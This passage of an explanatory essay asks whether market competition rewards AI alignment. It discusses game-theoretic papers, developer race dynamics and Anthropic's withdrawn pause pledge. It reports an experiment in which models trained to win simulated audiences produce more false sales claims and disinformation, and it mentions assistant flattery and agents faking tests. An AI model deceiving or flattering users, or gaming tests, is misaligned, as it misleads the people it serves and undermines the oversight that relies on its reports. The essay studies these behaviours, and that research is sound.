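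Anthropic had traded for only six days before the announcement, far too few to estimate *a* and *b*. The formula also can't divide the remaining 11.4% between the delay, the index and the forecast. The day's rise added about $190 billion to the company's value. If the delay caused a tenth of that, investors valued six weeks of extra caution at $19 billion. But they may equally have thought the delay harmful and bought for the other two reasons.

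A useful study would need many surprise announcements about alignment, each with an exact time and no other major news around it. It would also need several listed companies whose business is almost entirely AI models. Anthropic is the only leading AI developer that fits, since Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all sell much else. The Center for AI Safety's statement can't be used because it came out the day before trading began, so there was no earlier market price for comparison.

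Even a clean result would measure expected profit rather than customers' demand for alignment. Investors might welcome a safeguard because it made a lawsuit or a new law less likely, even if no customer chose Claude because of it.

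## Whether competition pushes developers toward alignment

If customers move to a better-aligned assistant, its rivals can align their own products equally well, compete on something else such as price, or make the same claims about alignment without changing their products. All three responses shrink the assistant's advantage, but only the first gives the rivals' customers a better-aligned product.

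In the logit example, one user in five valued alignment at $5 a month, and the aligned product took 55% of the market. The rival can return the market to an even or nearly even split in three ways. If it copies the feature, the 27% of alignment-valuing users who had stayed with it get the feature too. If it cuts its price by $1 a month, those users still lack the feature. If it only claims to have the feature and buyers believe it, the company that made the aligned product has a reason to stop paying for the work.

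A company can lose its whole advantage because alignment has spread to its competitors, so market share is a poor measure of whether competition is improving AI.

Fast copying also weakens the incentive to go first. Suppose a safeguard costs $30 million to develop and earns an extra $5 million a month until a rival copies it. It pays for itself only if rivals take more than six months to catch up. But once one company has a feature that customers want, a rival that ignores it falls to 45% of the market. Both companies may end up with the feature, higher costs and the same market shares as before. Customers benefit, as they do in a price war, but the companies would rather avoid the contest.

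AI companies have copied each other in moving both toward and away from alignment. Every leading assistant is now trained with methods like InstructGPT's, and OpenAI amended its Pentagon contract after a backlash. GPT-5 flattered users less than GPT-4o did, so competition hasn't pushed models steadily toward flattery. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that companies' safety frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Anthropic also followed OpenAI toward looser data retention, which weakened a safeguard that mostly protected potential victims of cyberattacks.

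### How biased advisers could serve a user well

The most optimistic theory doesn't require any company to be well aligned. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) models a user who makes decisions with advice from AI models whose providers each try to steer those decisions. The paper proves that the user can do as well as with a perfectly aligned model if the providers' biases differ in the right way.

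Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the user's utility, a score from 0 to 1 for taking action *a* when the true state of the world is *y*. Let *U*₁ to *U*ₖ be the scores that the *k* providers give the same outcome. The condition is that there are weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and state

−*ε* ≤ *u*(*a*, *y*) − [*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c*] ≤ *ε*

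If some weighted average of the providers' goals matches the user's goals to within *ε*, the user's expected utility is at most 2*ε* below what a perfectly aligned model would provide. This holds in every Nash equilibrium, where no provider could do better by changing only its own model.

An example adapted from the paper shows why. A doctor asks an AI model whether a patient needs drug A or drug B, and each is right for half of patients. The doctor scores 10 points for prescribing the right drug and nothing for the wrong one. Company A makes drug A, company B makes drug B, and each offers a model. Each company also scores 10 points when the patient gets the right drug, plus 15 whenever the doctor prescribes the company's own drug.

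Neither company is close to aligned with the doctor. But the doctor always prescribes one drug or the other, so the companies' average score is 10 points for the right drug plus a constant 7.5. With weights of one half and *c* = −7.5, the weighted sum plus *c* equals the doctor's score exactly, so *ε* is zero.

If company A had no competitor, its model would always recommend drug A. The company would average 20 points and the doctor 5. An honest model would earn the company only 17.5 points.

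Now suppose the doctor tests both models and uses the better one. If that model is sometimes wrong, the two companies' scores add up to less than 35, so at least one company gets less than 17.5. That company could switch to an honest model, which the doctor would then choose, and get 17.5. So an outcome is stable only if the doctor always gets the right answer.

The result depends on the biases cancelling out. If both companies profited from drug A, each would earn 20 points by always recommending it and 17.5 by being honest, so neither would change. This is worrying for consumer assistants, because if every provider earns more when people spend longer chatting, the providers share a bias that competition won't remove.

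Asking several biased models isn't enough. In another of Collina and colleagues' examples, a judge hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer whose combined goals exactly match the judge's. If each lawyer plans as though the other didn't exist, the judge averages 1.67 out of a possible 2 points. The judge gets the full benefit only if the lawyers respond to each other.

The main theorems also need these assumptions:

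- Each provider commits to a fixed model before the user chooses, and the providers reach an equilibrium.
- The user knows how each model behaves, draws the right conclusions from its answers and acts on them perfectly.
- All the providers have the same information, and any of them could deploy the perfectly aligned model at no extra cost.
- There is one user, or many users who all want the same thing.

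Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised. They relax the second assumption for users who choose by a logit formula, but the guarantee is then weaker and requires further conditions on what users and providers know. The assumption that users can judge the models is the hardest to accept, because users can't observe many of the qualities that matter. The assumption of no extra cost also leaves out the alignment tax.

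The condition itself is more plausible. Collina and colleagues created 100 AI raters by rewording one prompt and compared them with a target set of judgements on 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best weighted average of the raters had about half the squared error of the best single rater. It did even better on film ratings, where the target was people's average scores. A simple average, however, did worse on the film ratings than the best single rater. But reworded prompts vary more or less at random, whereas companies may share the same commercial interests.

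### Users who want different things

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, extends the theory to many users. Its results depend on whether a provider can treat each user differently, as an assistant with a memory can, or has to offer everyone the same model.

A simplified version of the paper's example shows the difference with two providers and two users. Provider 1 scores 1 point if user 1 learns the truth and 3 points if user 2 stays uninformed. Provider 2 has the same preferences with the users swapped. If each provider has to offer both users the same model, it earns 3 points by staying silent and 1 by telling the truth, so both stay silent and neither user learns anything.

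With personalisation, provider 1 can tell only user 1 the truth, and provider 2 can tell only user 2. Both users then learn the truth, and each provider gets 1 point instead of 3.

The general result requires each provider's goals to split into separate parts, one for each user. For each user, some non-negative weighted combination of the parts that concern them must also roughly match what they want. If so, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as with a perfectly aligned model that uses only the information the providers share. The guarantee still holds when a new user with quite different goals arrives, though without personalisation a new user can break it for everyone.

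Collina and colleagues found in American polling data that combinations of AI models' answers matched demographic groups better than any single model did. Among political groups, very conservative Americans were consistently the hardest to match.

The theory's guarantee depends on users being free to move to a better model. Personalisation has the drawback, which the theory leaves out, of making an assistant harder to leave because it remembers its user.

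Both papers also concern only the user's interests. By that standard, a model that helped someone build a weapon would serve that user better than one that refused. Competition that makes models honest with their users could therefore weaken safeguards that protect other people.

### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when models learn directly from competition. They used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: selling products, campaigning for political candidates and posting about the news.

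In the sales task, a model wrote competing pitches for each of 1,024 real products. GPT-4o-mini played twenty customers with different written personas, who chose the pitch they preferred and gave their reasons. El and Zou trained the model on the winning pitches and, in a second version, on the customers' reasons too. They then had it write pitches for 1,024 new products, and GPT-4o compared each pitch with the product description to look for false claims. The other two tasks worked the same way. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

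The second version beat the untrained model between 50.5% and 57.5% of the time, depending on the model and task. The table shows how often GPT-4o found each problem in its messages.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
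| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The problems became more common in nine of the ten comparisons. In one case, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. But most of the changes were small. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, reflects an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% for Qwen on social media. Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation is an increase from 23 to about 27 misleading pitches out of 1,024.

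The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography, misrepresentation still rose by an average of 18% and populism by 19%. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

Real people preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, which is close to its win rate with simulated customers and gives the simulation some support. But they only said which pitch made them more likely to buy. They didn't receive the products, so they couldn't discover that a claim was false, such as a watch case being silicone. Real sellers face returns, bad reviews and lawsuits, and may lose the premium that customers pay for a trusted name. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented claims, and that a simulated audience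 might prefer writing that resembles its own. They also compared the trained models only with untrained ones, so some of the change could have come from the extra training itself rather than the audience's preferences.

The experiment is compatible with Collina and colleagues' theory because people choose with different information in each. In the theory, the doctor picks a model after seeing how often it is right, while in the experiment, the simulated customers picked a pitch after reading it. Competition rewards whatever the person choosing can observe. That should make a coding agent more honest if its buyer tests the code, but it could make a sales agent less honest if shoppers see only the advert. The shop also pays for the sales agent, not the shoppers, and it may want the agent to deceive them.

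Companies can also refuse such business. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task through OpenAI's paid service, OpenAI's system rejected the job. They found no similar restriction on training for sales or social media.

### Races that leave every company worse off

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, is the classic account of how competition can reduce safety. It gives several reasons why the market fails to reward safety. Customers, and even developers, may not know how dangerous a system is. Much of the harm falls on people who aren't customers, including future generations, so they can't switch to a safer product. A company can't pay damages beyond what it owns, so it has little extra financial reason to prevent a disaster ten times worse than one that would already bankrupt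 it. And if progress is fast enough, a company could gain a decisive lead before customers or courts have time to react.

Competition makes this worse when being first is valuable. The illustrative numbers below show what one company gains from being careful or rushing, depending on what its rival does.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 6 | 1 |
| Company rushes | 8 | 3 |

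Suppose two competing companies each choose whether to rush or be careful. Each company's payoff is 2 higher if it rushes, whatever its rival does. Both therefore rush and get 3 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had been careful. This is a collective action problem, and it can arise even when every company would prefer to be careful.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield list five things that make cooperation easier. Four correspond to numbers in the table: a larger gain from being careful together (6), a smaller loss from being careful while the rival rushes (1), a smaller gain from rushing alone (8), and a larger loss if both rush (3). The fifth is trust. If the law reduced the gain from rushing alone from 8 to 5, a company would do better to be careful if it thought its rival was at least two-thirds likely to do the same.

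Such a race isn't inevitable. Drug companies also want to be first, but regulation and liability stop them from skipping safety tests. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* assumes at least a moderate advantage from being first, but notes that in many markets later entrants do better. Anthropic is a partial example. It released its first assistant after ChatGPT, and by October 2026 it had more paying customers than OpenAI among businesses that use Ramp.

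### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy offered a way to test whether one company could hold back alone. It required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company withdrew that commitment on 24 February 2026 without ever having paused training under it.

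Anthropic's main argument was about safety. It wrote that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It was more direct about commercial pressure in a statement to Business Insider, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' involvement.

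Anthropic (2026) presented the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The policy (Anthropic, 2026) now has a separate section of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors. Anthropic had revised it three more times by 26 May. Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders now expected some effort from the company, "but nothing that would much interfere with business plans".

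The withdrawal suggests that Anthropic didn't expect customers to pay for a long pause. If enough customers had been willing to, Anthropic could have paused alone and stayed profitable, and competitors' behaviour would have mattered much less. Even the safety argument depends on this, because a company that pauses loses influence mainly by losing customers, investors and staff to faster rivals.

The logit example shows how much loyalty a pause would require. Suppose the pause lets a rival gain a lead worth $5 a month to every user. To keep half the market, the company that paused would need nearly a third of all users to be so committed that they would never leave. If the lead grew to $10 a month, the company would need 43%.

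Anthropic's decision is weaker evidence about less burdensome kinds of alignment. A company can doubt that customers would pay for an open-ended pause and still expect them to pay for an agent that doesn't fake its tests. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in getting out of the pledge, whatever it believed about the market.

Public reactions can track safety policy loosely. Anthropic withdrew the pledge three days before the Pentagon's deadline, and Claude's downloads doubled that same week. Many of the new users were rewarding the company for keeping its limits on surveillance and weapons, and probably few of them knew it had just withdrawn the pledge.

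### Limits that every company would share

By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both discussing limits that AI companies would agree on. Such talks make sense if each company expects to lose by holding back alone. In the table above, an agreement that took 3 points from any company that rushed would make being careful the better choice whatever the rival did. A company that expected customers to reward its restraint would have less reason to want such an agreement, because it would lose its advantage if its rivals held back too.

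But companies can have other motives for wanting shared limits. A leading developer might hope the limits will hold back smaller rivals or prevent stricter laws. Competitors who agree to slow down may also face antitrust questions, because the law restricts companies from making agreements that leave customers worse off.

The recent training delays at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that both companies will accept losing a few weeks without the kind of agreement proposed, perhaps because they could absorb the delay or because the danger looked immediate. An agreement would help most with restrictions lasting years, which would require a far greater sacrifice.

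Any agreement would also need inspection, since each company could still gain by rushing in secret. Inspectors would have to see how fast a company's research was moving. Anthropic redacted that kind of information from METR's October assessment to keep it from rivals.
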